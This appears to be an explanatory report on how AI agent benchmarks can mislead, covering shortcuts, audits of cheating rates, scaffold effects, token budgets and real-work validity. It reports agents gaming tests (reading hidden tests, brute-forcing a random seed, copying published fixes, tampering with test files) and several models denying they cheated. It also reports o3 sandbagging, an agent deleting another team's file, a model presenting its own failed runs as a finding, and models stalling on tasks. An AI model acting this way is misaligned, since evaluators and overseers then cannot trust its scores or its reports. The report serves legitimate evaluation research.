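| Hidden state | Files or settings that should stay hidden | The agent's machine held the corrected code and the hidden tests, and the agent read both | Keep them on a separate machine |
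| Generation mechanism | A pattern in how a program produces the task | A program always listed causes before their effects | Shuffle the order |
| Interaction feedback | Scores or error messages that reveal the target | An agent reconstructed hidden values from error reports over more than 400 submissions | Limit what the feedback reveals |
| Evaluation pipeline | A fault in how the benchmark runs or scores the work | Memory survived between rounds of a contest, so the agent's program could learn which tactic beat a fixed opponent | Clear the memory and vary the opponent |

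### A case where the code looks innocent

The example in the third row is the causal-discovery test, in which the order of the variables revealed part of the answer. In such a task, it is harder to work out which variable causes the other than to find that the two are related, because two quantities that rise and fall together may look much the same in the data whichever is the cause.

The agent's program considered only variables listed earlier in the data as possible causes of each variable. If the data listed rain, wet roads and accidents, in that order, the program would never test whether accidents cause rain. It would only need to decide whether rain affects wet roads and whether either affects accidents, which ordinary regression can often do. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and the order determines the direction of any effect in each pair. Restricting possible causes to earlier variables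 raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639.

A reviewer who read only the agent's code would probably approve it, since researchers in this field often make assumptions about the order of variables. Only someone who knew how the generator arranged the data would see the problem. If the generator shuffled the variables, a cause would come before its effect only about half the time, and the agent's assumption that causes come first would help little.

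In another of these constructed tests, an agent had to choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and learn from the results. The payoffs came from a random number generator that started from a fixed number, the seed. One agent tried about 200,000 seeds until it found the one that reproduced the first round. It could then calculate the best choice for every later round and scored 1.0, compared with about 0.4 for a genuine strategy. The agent opened no forbidden file in either test, so a list of file accesses would not have revealed the shortcut.

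### What the audit found

Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 stored runs from 15 benchmarks. The most striking result came from Frontier Science, OpenAI's test of scientific research tasks. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 together passed 494 of 960 runs. HackDetect flagged 331 of those passes (67%) as misleading, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. Counting only the unflagged passes lowers the pass rate from about 51% to about 17%.

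AutoLab's headline figure, 24 of 36 tasks, is similar but counts tasks that offered a shortcut, including the table-joining task and others in which the agent did honest work. It reflects how the benchmark was built and gives little evidence of how often agents exploited it.

The rate was below 22% in every other group of runs, and zero in five of them. An overall rate would mean little, because Shao and colleagues had selected the runs from five benchmarks as suspicious. Of these five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified had the highest rate, at 21.7%, but the rate in a random sample of its runs could be much lower.

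HackDetect also makes mistakes. It flagged 31 of the 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, and 29 of those 31 were real cases of copying (a precision of 0.94). It missed 9 of the 38 real cases (a recall of 0.76). If both rates held for all 494 passes, about 400 of them would be misleading. This estimate is rough because only 12 of the labelled runs were genuine solutions. HackDetect wrongly flagged two of those 12, and a sample this small is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 2% to 48%.

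For five cases, Shao and colleagues could also calculate the inflation G, which is the score with the shortcut minus the score without it. G was 1.00 for the missing summary, 0.859 and 0.835 for two cases from the EdgeBench benchmark, 0.621 for causal discovery, and 0.447 for Frontier Science. These values show that a shortcut can account for most of a score. They are poor evidence of typical inflation, because G can be calculated only for cases with a usable comparison, and the causal-discovery case was a deliberate probe.

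Shao and colleagues describe the 0.447 gap on Frontier Science as a comparison with the same tasks run without access to the source. But 0.447 is also the difference between the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and that of the remaining runs (0.403). If the gap comes from comparing those two groups, part of it could have a cause other than access to the source. For example, papers that are easy to find may also concern easier questions.

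### Finding an answer and working one out

The agents in Frontier Science did not necessarily break any rule, since searching the literature is normal in research. But Shao and colleagues stress that permitted behaviour can still undermine a measurement. Which conclusions it undermines depends on what the score is claimed to show.

When an agent answers a question by finding a published result, its success is evidence that it can search for answers but almost no evidence that it can derive them. Suppose a chemist wants the result of a calculation that someone published last year. An agent that finds the paper and reports the result correctly has done what the chemist needed, probably faster and more reliably than by repeating the calculation. But if the chemist then asks about a compound that nobody has studied, there is no paper to find, and the earlier success is no reason to expect that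 the agent can do the calculation.

If every question comes from a paper, the test also doesn't show what an agent does when no answer exists, or whether it can tell a sound paper from a flawed one. An evaluator interested in search would want to include questions that test both. One interested in derivation would have to cut off access to the papers or use unpublished problems, and would still have to consider whether the model had memorised the answers in training.

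An agent can also pass a programming task by copying a public fix into its repository, without diagnosing the fault. A company that wanted the repair might be content with the result, but it should not expect the same agent to fix a fault in private code that has no public fix.

### Shortcuts on other benchmarks

Other audits have found similar behaviour in ordinary evaluations. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs. They used language models to search some of the logs for shortcuts and checked a sample of the flagged runs by hand.

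AssistantBench asks agents to find information on the web. In eight identified cases, an agent had come across the benchmark's own answers, either in the published dataset or in a paper. Some agents also gained accuracy by guessing from common patterns without doing the required search. On two science benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests.

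In another case, the evaluator supplied the shortcut. One agent in τ-bench's official repository had worked examples in its prompt, and some of them were actual benchmark tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and removed the agent from their analysis. The agent's behavior would not have looked like cheating, because the tasks were already in its prompt.

An agent may also be able to tamper with the tests themselves. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, did not properly protect its test files, so an agent could pass without doing the job. This finding does not show that any published SWE-Lancer score came from tampering.

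Cybersecurity tests have produced some of the highest cheating rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on 23 tasks. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching for a published solution or reading the answer from the evaluation software's files. Earlier audits of such tests found much lower rates, including 0.3% in one set of logs.

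A warning in the prompt that listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure reduced the share of runs with an attempt to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with the warning than without it. The remaining attempts relied less on web searches and more on probing the test's infrastructure. Asking an agent whether it cheated cannot replace reading the log. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated and most would not admit it.

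### Inflation and rankings

Even when every model takes the same flawed benchmark, the flaws can distort the ranking as well as the scores unless the models exploit them to a similar degree.

Shortcuts raise a score in the same way as a grader's false passes. If s is the share of runs that an agent would pass honestly, and c the share of the rest that it passes through a shortcut, then

score = s + (1 − s)c.

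Suppose one agent solves half the tasks without shortcuts (s = 0.50) and another solves 40% (s = 0.40). If shortcuts turn 30% of each agent's failures into passes (c = 0.30), the agents score 0.65 and 0.58. The better agent still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from ten points to seven. If the better agent rarely takes shortcuts and has c = 0.02, it scores 0.51 and ranks below the weaker one. If it never takes them, the weaker agent scores higher once shortcuts turn more than one in six of its failures into passes.

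Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test that measures this on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

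An evaluator cannot use these rates directly as c in the formula. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary the agent should respect, which may not raise any score. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. An agent that cheats often in these scenarios may also have no opportunity to cheat on a different benchmark. But the rates differ so much between models that an evaluator cannot assume c is the same for all of them.

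The cybersecurity study *Every Model Cheats* (2026) measured directly how cheating affected scores. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks, eight of them without cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten, two of them without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore passed nearly twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 in total, but four times as many without cheating. A model that passed nine tasks, all without cheating, would rank below GPT-5.4 on total passes despite having solved more than four times as many tasks without cheating.

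Inflation can also leave a ranking intact. In Frontier Science, HackDetect flagged 65.0% of GPT-5.5's passes and 69.7% of Kimi K2.6's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 led by 283 passes to 211 with the flagged runs included and by about 99 to 64 without them. An evaluator could learn that the ranking held only by auditing both models.

### Capable agents that fail

Scores that are too low can do as much damage as scores that are too high. A company may reject an agent that would have served it well, and a safety team may conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability when something in the test prevented the model from showing it.

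Most of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues found in 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks were of this kind. In one task, the answer key and the tool gave different dates of birth for the same person. In another, the reservation and the flight database disagreed about the flight's date. An agent that relied on the information it received could do everything right and still fail. This is why leaving out the 25 tasks nearly doubled average pass^5, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

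Kapoor and colleagues found at least one environmental obstacle, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. These obstacles did not necessarily cause the failures, because on two of the benchmarks almost every run, including the successful ones, contained a failed tool call. To find out how much an obstacle matters, an evaluator has to remove it and run the agent again. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which installing missing software packages raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10%.

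Instructions can also keep an agent from giving a correct answer. The instructions in AssistantBench were not to guess, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, declined to answer even when they had found the right information, because they were unsure it was sufficient. Scoring these responses as failures would underrate the models' ability to find information, but could be reasonable if the test is meant to measure whether agents give useful answers.

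Refusals need the same treatment. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that they had underestimated some models' cyber abilities because the models declined to continue or quietly stopped engaging with the task. A refusal is relevant to whether the product will help an ordinary user attack a network, but it doesn't show whether the model could carry out the attack once someone had got around its safeguards.

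A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing too well on science questions would be penalised, so it should answer some of them wrongly. To someone who saw only the final answers, these errors would have looked like a lack of knowledge.

### Failing before the real test begins

An agent may fail a long task before it needs the capability being tested. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond End-to-End Success* with a simulated computer network. The task was meant to test whether agents retain information over a long run. The agent had to find a value, complete two to 20 other steps, and then use the value again.

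Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only five of 15 runs. In nine of the ten failures, the agent never found the value it was supposed to remember, so the low score is not good evidence of a weak memory. Judging by the logs, it seems to have missed the value because it kept trying to log in to one service when it should have been exploring others over the web.

To test this explanation, Shao, Fang and colleagues ran the task in matched pairs. In one run of each pair, the agent received a hint explaining which services used which connection method, and in the other it received an equally long message with no useful information. The agent found the value in 83 of 87 runs with the hint and in 57 of 87 without it. If the hint had no effect, a result this uneven would occur about three times in a million. The overall success rate was 94.3% with the hint and 64.4% without it.

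With the hint, nearly every run reached the value, and 86 of the 88 that did so went on to succeed. This largely answers the concern that runs which reach the value are a favourable selection, which would make their success weak evidence about memory in general.

However, the diagnosis did not hold for a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The same hint had the opposite effect, and finding the value no longer reliably predicted success. An explanation for one model's low score may therefore be wrong for its successor, even on the same task.

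### Dropping tasks after seeing the results

Removing faulty tasks from a test can distort its scores if the results influenced which tasks evaluators examined for faults. For example, an agent that passes ten of 50 tasks scores 20%. If evaluators remove any 25 of the 40 tasks it failed, its score rises to 40%, even if nothing was wrong with those tasks.

That is almost the same rise as in the airline tasks, so the rise alone is not evidence that the removed tasks were faulty. The evidence is the faults themselves, such as two different dates of birth, which a reader can often check without knowing whether the agents passed or failed.

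Kirgis and colleagues started from tasks that almost every agent failed, and the rubric they gave their language-model judges excluded any run that had passed. The corrected average may therefore still include some undeserved passes.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a fault. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 tasks by hand, and Cuadron and colleagues flagged 24 in a separate review, but only 20 tasks were on both lists. GPT-5 flagged 35 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. Removing the flagged tasks leaves between 15 and 26, depending on the reviewer, and a strict reviewer may remove tasks that are merely difficult.

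Dropping tasks can also change what the test measures. About ten of the 25 faulty tasks concern cancellations, so the remaining half may be weaker evidence about how an agent handles cancellations. The 40.0% average covers only the remaining tasks. If someone repaired the other 25, the average for the full set could fall anywhere between 20%, if the agents failed all the repaired tasks, and 70%, if they passed them all every time.

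Cheating can also distort a score, because a run can pass without showing the capability being tested. In the cybersecurity study, the models made 506 attempts with ordinary instructions and passed 210 times, 78 of them by cheating. Counting the cheated passes as failures gives a success rate of 26.1%, and excluding those runs gives 30.8%. If the models could have solved all 78 honestly, the rate would be 41.5%. Kouremetis treats 26.1% as the real solve rate, but that figure is closer to a lower limit because an agent that looked up an answer might also have been able to work it out.

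Repairing the task and running every agent again avoids most of these difficulties, because the new runs supply the missing evidence. Where that costs too much, reviewers can judge the instructions, rules and answer keys before they see any results, and then examine passed runs as carefully as failed ones. If the conclusion depends on which reviewer's list of faulty tasks they use, the existing runs are not enough to determine whether it is correct.

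## Separating the model from its scaffold

Even when the tasks are sound and the agent takes no shortcuts, its score measures the model and scaffold together. An airline that reads "70% on refunds" next to a model's name may expect a similar result after connecting the model to its own software. Whether it gets one depends on how much the scaffold contributed to the 70%.

### What the scaffold controls

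*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) describes a scaffold as three procedures that run in a loop. The first builds the context, which is everything the model sees at that step. After the model responds, the second turns the response into an action, collects the result and updates the stored state. The third determines whether the run stops.

The same model could pass a test in one scaffold and fail it in another. Suppose a flight search for Mia Li returns 40 flights. One scaffold gives the model all 40, while another cuts the list to ten, dropping the only flights after 11 a.m. If the model then misspells a field in its booking request, one scaffold may return a helpful error message and another may end the run.

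*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the scaffold more finely, into eight components. It separates sandboxing (the technical limits on what an agent can reach) from permissions (what the agent may do without asking) because either can fail alone. For example, an agent confined to one folder can still delete the wrong file in it.

### A worked example

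Suppose two models each run in two scaffolds, with these success rates:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 56 | 58 |
| Scaffold's average | 65 | 53 | 59 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The models' averages are each 1 point from 59, so the variance between models is 1. The scaffolds' averages are each 6 points from 59, so the variance between scaffolds is 36.

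If the two effects simply added up, model A would score 60 + 65 − 59 = 66 in scaffold 1. It scores 70, 4 points more. The other three scores also differ from their predicted values by 4, so the *interaction*, the part that comes from particular pairings of model and scaffold, has a variance of 16. The three parts add up to 53, the total variance of the four scores.

The models account for only 2% of that total, but they are not interchangeable. Model A leads by ten points in scaffold 1 and trails by six in scaffold 2, and these differences nearly cancel in the averages.

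Some papers instead calculate the variance between models within each scaffold and average the results, which gives (25 + 9)/2 = 17 here. The same calculation for scaffolds within each model gives (100 + 4)/2 = 52. Wang and colleagues prove that both averages include the interaction, which is 16 here, so 17 is 1 + 16 and 52 is 36 + 16. Adding the interaction to both doesn't change which is larger, but it lowers the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance from 36 to about 3.

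### The case that scaffolds matter more

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that scaffolds often cause at least as much variance as models do on long tasks among leading models of similar ability. They reason that a model receives only the information that the scaffold passes to it. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it cannot correct one that the scaffold never reports. This reasoning explains why scaffolds matter but does not establish how large their effect is.

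Some of the evidence comes from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. That difference is larger than the 4.9 points separating the six leading models in the standard scaffold. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, switching between two scaffolds changed the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 by 34 points each, and o4-mini's by 48.

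The SWE-bench Pro comparison depends on which models it includes, since the top models on a leaderboard usually have similar scores. Across the whole leaderboard, scores ranged from 1.5% to 61.5% in September 2026, according to Morph, which sells a search tool for coding agents. The "standard" conditions also varied, since some of those runs had a limit of 50 turns and others 250.

The large gaps between scaffolds on the 50-task test are also hard to generalise from. Its leaderboard page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, lists o3 at both 46% and 0%, and GPT-4.1 at both 44% and 2%. A scaffold in which capable models solve almost nothing is probably faulty or poorly suited to them. Such gaps show that a scaffold can hide a model's ability, but not how much competent scaffolds usually differ. Most entries come from a single run, and two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 in the same scaffold scored 14 points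 apart.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history and did not retry failed tools. The improved one shortened the history, described the tools more briefly, and retried. The full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. Each score is the average of two runs:

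| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance between scaffolds averaged 18.48 and the variance between models averaged 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. Counting the interaction between scaffold and model separately gives variances of about 16.7 for scaffolds, 0.6 for models and 1.8 for the interaction. Zhang and colleagues also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on half-point differences, each equivalent to one task in one of the two runs.

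The two runs of each pairing differed by at most one task, so random variation does not explain the scaffolds' effect. But tests of this kind usually vary more between runs, and a third run might have differed more.

### The choice of models and scaffolds

For this experiment, Zhang and colleagues chose models whose scores on a coding leaderboard were within a point of one another, then built scaffolds that ranged from minimal to full. This design favours a large ratio. Without the minimal scaffold, the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3.

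A single bad scaffold can greatly increase the variance between scaffolds. If the worked example had a third scaffold in which both models scored 10, that variance would rise from 36 to about 558, even though the models and the first two scaffolds would be the same.

In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified submitted between 2023 and 2026. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared in only one scaffold, so the data could not separate those models' contributions from the scaffold's. Bulut therefore also analysed a subset of ten models and ten scaffolds in which every model had run in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had run with at least two models.

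In that subset, models accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 14% and particular pairings of the two for 5%. The intervals are wide, from 54% to 93% for models and from 2% to 39% for scaffolds. The shares were similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 88% for models, 8% for scaffolds and 4% for pairings.

These results do not refute Zhang and colleagues, who exclude comparisons in which one model is far more capable than another. But "similar ability" is hard to define independently of scaffolds, because leaderboard scores depend on them too, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

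Other controlled studies give mixed results. Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Scaffolds and their interaction with models accounted for about a quarter of the variance, but the choice of scaffold could still have a large effect for one model on one kind of task. On questions about long patient histories, Gemma4-26B scored 49% in the ZeroClaw scaffold and 77% in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold.

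Results from *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, support the thesis. Moving one model, HY4, to a different scaffold raised its score by 11.0 points, while changing the model and keeping the scaffold fixed made differences of 5.1 and 6.0 points in two comparisons. The scaffold comparison involves only one model and two scaffolds.

### Comparing a new scaffold with a rerun

These variances don't show whether a difference between two particular scaffolds is larger than chance would produce. Liu and Han (2026) tested this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by comparing changing the scaffold with a *rerun*, in which nothing changes.

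Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds that programmers use: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool and does not shorten the history. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted most of the rest, a set of 447. Liu and Han reran every model, five of them in all three scaffolds. They blocked internet access because DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix 71% of the time in early trials.

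On the hard tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13% after a rerun, 13% after switching scaffolds, and 26% after switching models. No scaffold was consistently best. On the larger set, the difference between two scaffolds running the same model was reliably within five points in eight of 12 comparisons. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

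Some pairings did differ. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the others, probably because of a limit on the length of each response. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 34 of its runs ended there. Raising the limit seemed to help, though the improvement was not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent, so one model's results would have poorly predicted the other's.

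Scaffolds differed more in cost than in success rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the number of tasks solved. The cost gap depended on the model. On the hard tasks, a run with Claude Opus 5.5 cost 8% more in the most expensive scaffold than in the cheapest, while a run with HY4-Preview cost 1.7 to 2 times as much.

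Zhang and colleagues may have found much larger effects on the same benchmark partly because they allowed only 50 steps per task, while Liu and Han allowed 300. In Zhang and colleagues' logs, the minimal scaffold often reached a plausible fix and then ran out of steps. Mini-SWE-agent, also a minimal scaffold, averaged 80 steps on the hard tasks with GLM-5.3-Flash and 141 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a limit of 50 would have stopped many of its runs. Repeating the 50-step experiment with a higher limit would test this explanation.

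The evidence suggests that a poor or badly matched scaffold can matter more than the choice between two leading models, but established coding scaffolds often give similar success rates when they have enough resources.

### Fixing the scaffold or varying it

In a *fixed* or *locked* design, an evaluator compares models by running them all in the same scaffold. As *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out, this cancels out any advantage the scaffold gives to every model. The comparison is still biased if the scaffold suits some models better than others. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in one web-browsing scaffold and OpenAI models in another, so using either scaffold for every model would have favoured one company's models.

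A *factorial* design runs every model in every scaffold, which reveals such interactions. The smallest is a 2 × 2 grid, as in the worked example. This design requires more runs, and its averages are useful only if the scaffolds resemble the ones people will use. For example, Model A's higher average is irrelevant to an airline whose software works like scaffold 2.

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
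| Model A does better than model B in this scaffold | Both models in that scaffold |
| This scaffold improves model A | Model A with and without the change, plus reruns |
| Model A is usually better, whatever the scaffold | Both models in several representative scaffolds |
| This product is better than that one | Both complete products, each with its own scaffold |

As the last row shows, separating the model from its scaffold can be useful even though customers use them together. An airline buying a finished agent doesn't need to separate them, but a company choosing a model for its own scaffold does, and so does anyone who attributes a higher score to progress in models.

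It may be impossible to separate a model completely from its scaffold, because developers train some models to work with particular scaffolds. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one scaffold's trajectories lost up to 29 points when run with another.

Averages over scaffolds can be especially misleading for safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that scaffolds had little effect on safety scores overall, but changed one DeepSeek model's score on a test of truthfulness by up to 47.5 points. Gertler and colleagues also cite preliminary tests by OpenAI of its models' tendency to compromise computer systems outside the scope of a task. The measured tendency could be more than 100 times lower with a production scaffold and prompt than in the research setup. Someone who wants to know how a product behaves should therefore test it in the scaffold its users will have.

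### The effect of a token budget

A limit on tokens can reverse a comparison. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks with several strategies. One made independent attempts and kept the best, while another used feedback to revise a single attempt:

| Token budget | Independent attempts | Revision after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| 5,000 | 77.8% | 93.3% |

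Revision needs enough tokens to produce an attempt, read the feedback and try again. An evaluator who tested only the smaller token budget would have rejected revision, even though it worked better with the larger one.

Liu and Han estimated how a token budget would affect scaffolds by counting a finished run as a failure if its output exceeded a given length. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three scaffolds solved about 83% of tasks without a budget. With a budget of about 7,900 output tokens, Claude Code solved 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%, a gap of almost 20 points between the highest and lowest. The figures with a budget are estimates, because an agent that knew about the limit might have worked differently.

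Even when agents have equal budgets, the result of a comparison depends on what the budget counts. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. This overhead would count against Claude Code under a limit on input tokens but not under a limit on steps. The budget should match the claim, so a test of which agent is cheaper to use should limit the price per task.

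Success rates at several token budgets are more informative than a single score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated a range of token limits to estimate how success rates change with budget. One of the models tested seemed to use up its tokens without making progress, in which case a larger budget would not have helped. More reasoning does not reliably help either, since a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues.

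### How many runs a comparison needs

A single run can make two equal scaffolds look different. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

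Comparisons between scaffolds are less reliable on small tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four scaffolds on 15 of τ-bench's retail tasks, and its scores ranged from 53.3% to 73.3%. An exact repeat of the 73.3% run scored 86.7%. Gertler and colleagues mention a sixfold difference between two scaffolds on another benchmark, 2% against 12%. That benchmark has 50 tasks, so if each scaffold tried each task once, the difference is between one success and six, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

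An evaluator can estimate how many runs are enough. Let d be the share of tasks whose outcome changes between two identical runs, n the number of tasks, and r the number of runs of each system. The smallest difference that a comparison will detect about 80% of the time is roughly

2.8 × √(d / (n × r)).

With d = 0.13, 445 tasks and one run each, the formula gives 4.8 points, close to Liu and Han's more exact figure of about five. Detecting a two-point difference on 500 tasks would take five or six runs of each system, or about three if only 7% of outcomes change between runs. The formula is too optimistic for very small tests. With 45 tasks and one run each, Liu and Han calculate that a 13-point difference would be detected only about half the time.

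More runs cannot make up for testing too few tasks or too few scaffolds. In the worked example, a thousand runs in scaffold 1 would confirm that model A leads by ten points there, but would not reveal that model B is better in scaffold 2.

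## From test results to real work

An agent can pass a sound test in the same scaffold its users will have and still disappoint them. Kirgis and colleagues use the term *external validity* for whether an ability measured in a benchmark carries over to the setting where people want to use it. An ability is more likely to carry over when the work requires the same things as the test, but most work also requires things the test doesn't.

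τ-bench defined the one correct outcome for Mia Li's booking in advance. A real customer might only ask an airline to "sort out" a cancelled trip, leaving the agent to find out whether that means a refund, a later flight or a hotel room. The airline also has standards that no program checks, such as whether the next employee can follow the agent's notes. A test conversation ends within 30 agent actions, while a dispute over a group booking can last for weeks. Live customers are also less predictable than simulated ones. τ-bench's database is reset for every run, but a wrong refund stays in an airline's accounts and can mislead whoever opens them next.

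These differences don't always matter. Looking up a baggage fee is nearly the same task in a test as at work. A researcher can find out how much a difference matters by changing only that feature of the test.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified passes a patch if the code then passes the project's tests. In a real project, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, also has to agree to merge it. Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects review 296 patches for the benchmark's tasks. Five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the patches, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The study covered 95 of the 500 tasks, and the models' test scores on those tasks were close to their scores on the full set.

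The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted it or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. Such decisions are partly subjective, so Whitfill and colleagues included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Whitfill and colleagues therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%.

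After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches had not fixed the fault or had broken other code, and better tests might have caught these problems. Others worked but were verbose or did not follow the project's conventions. The gap therefore includes both errors that the tests missed and requirements that they were not designed to check.

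The standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 54% to 80%. The model with a 34% merge rate would then have an adjusted score between 43% and 63%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse. But they also agreed to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The gap was similar when success meant that a maintainer thought the patch was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

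It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and adjusted merge rates is growing. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when Whitfill and colleagues included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Work judged by an employer's standard

Repairing a known fault is a fairly well-defined task. Epoch AI tested models on a wider range of tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the share of rubric items that the work satisfies, and a task counts as ready for automation at 100% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

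*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On Epoch's own tasks, which people graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. An employer who saw only the index would have no reason to expect this gap. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

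A score of 65% does not mean a model can do 65% of the work, because the items it satisfied may be the easy ones and a single serious mistake can make the rest useless. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget for an experiment too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every submission if a person had made it. They also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to check its own work may not solve the problem.

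The finding that no model met the standard on any task depends partly on how Epoch chose the tasks. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If the testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, models can continue to fall short on every remaining task even as they take over more of the work. The 17-point difference also comes from just 11 tasks, all from one organisation. A 50-point change on one task would move a model's average by about 4.5 points, so a few tasks could account for much of the difference.

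### What a time horizon measures

METR expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks, it uses an expert's estimate instead. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates. One way to write the curve is

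p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is h/4^(1/b), which is a quarter of h if b = 1 and a sixteenth of h if b = 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in the length of task they complete reliably.

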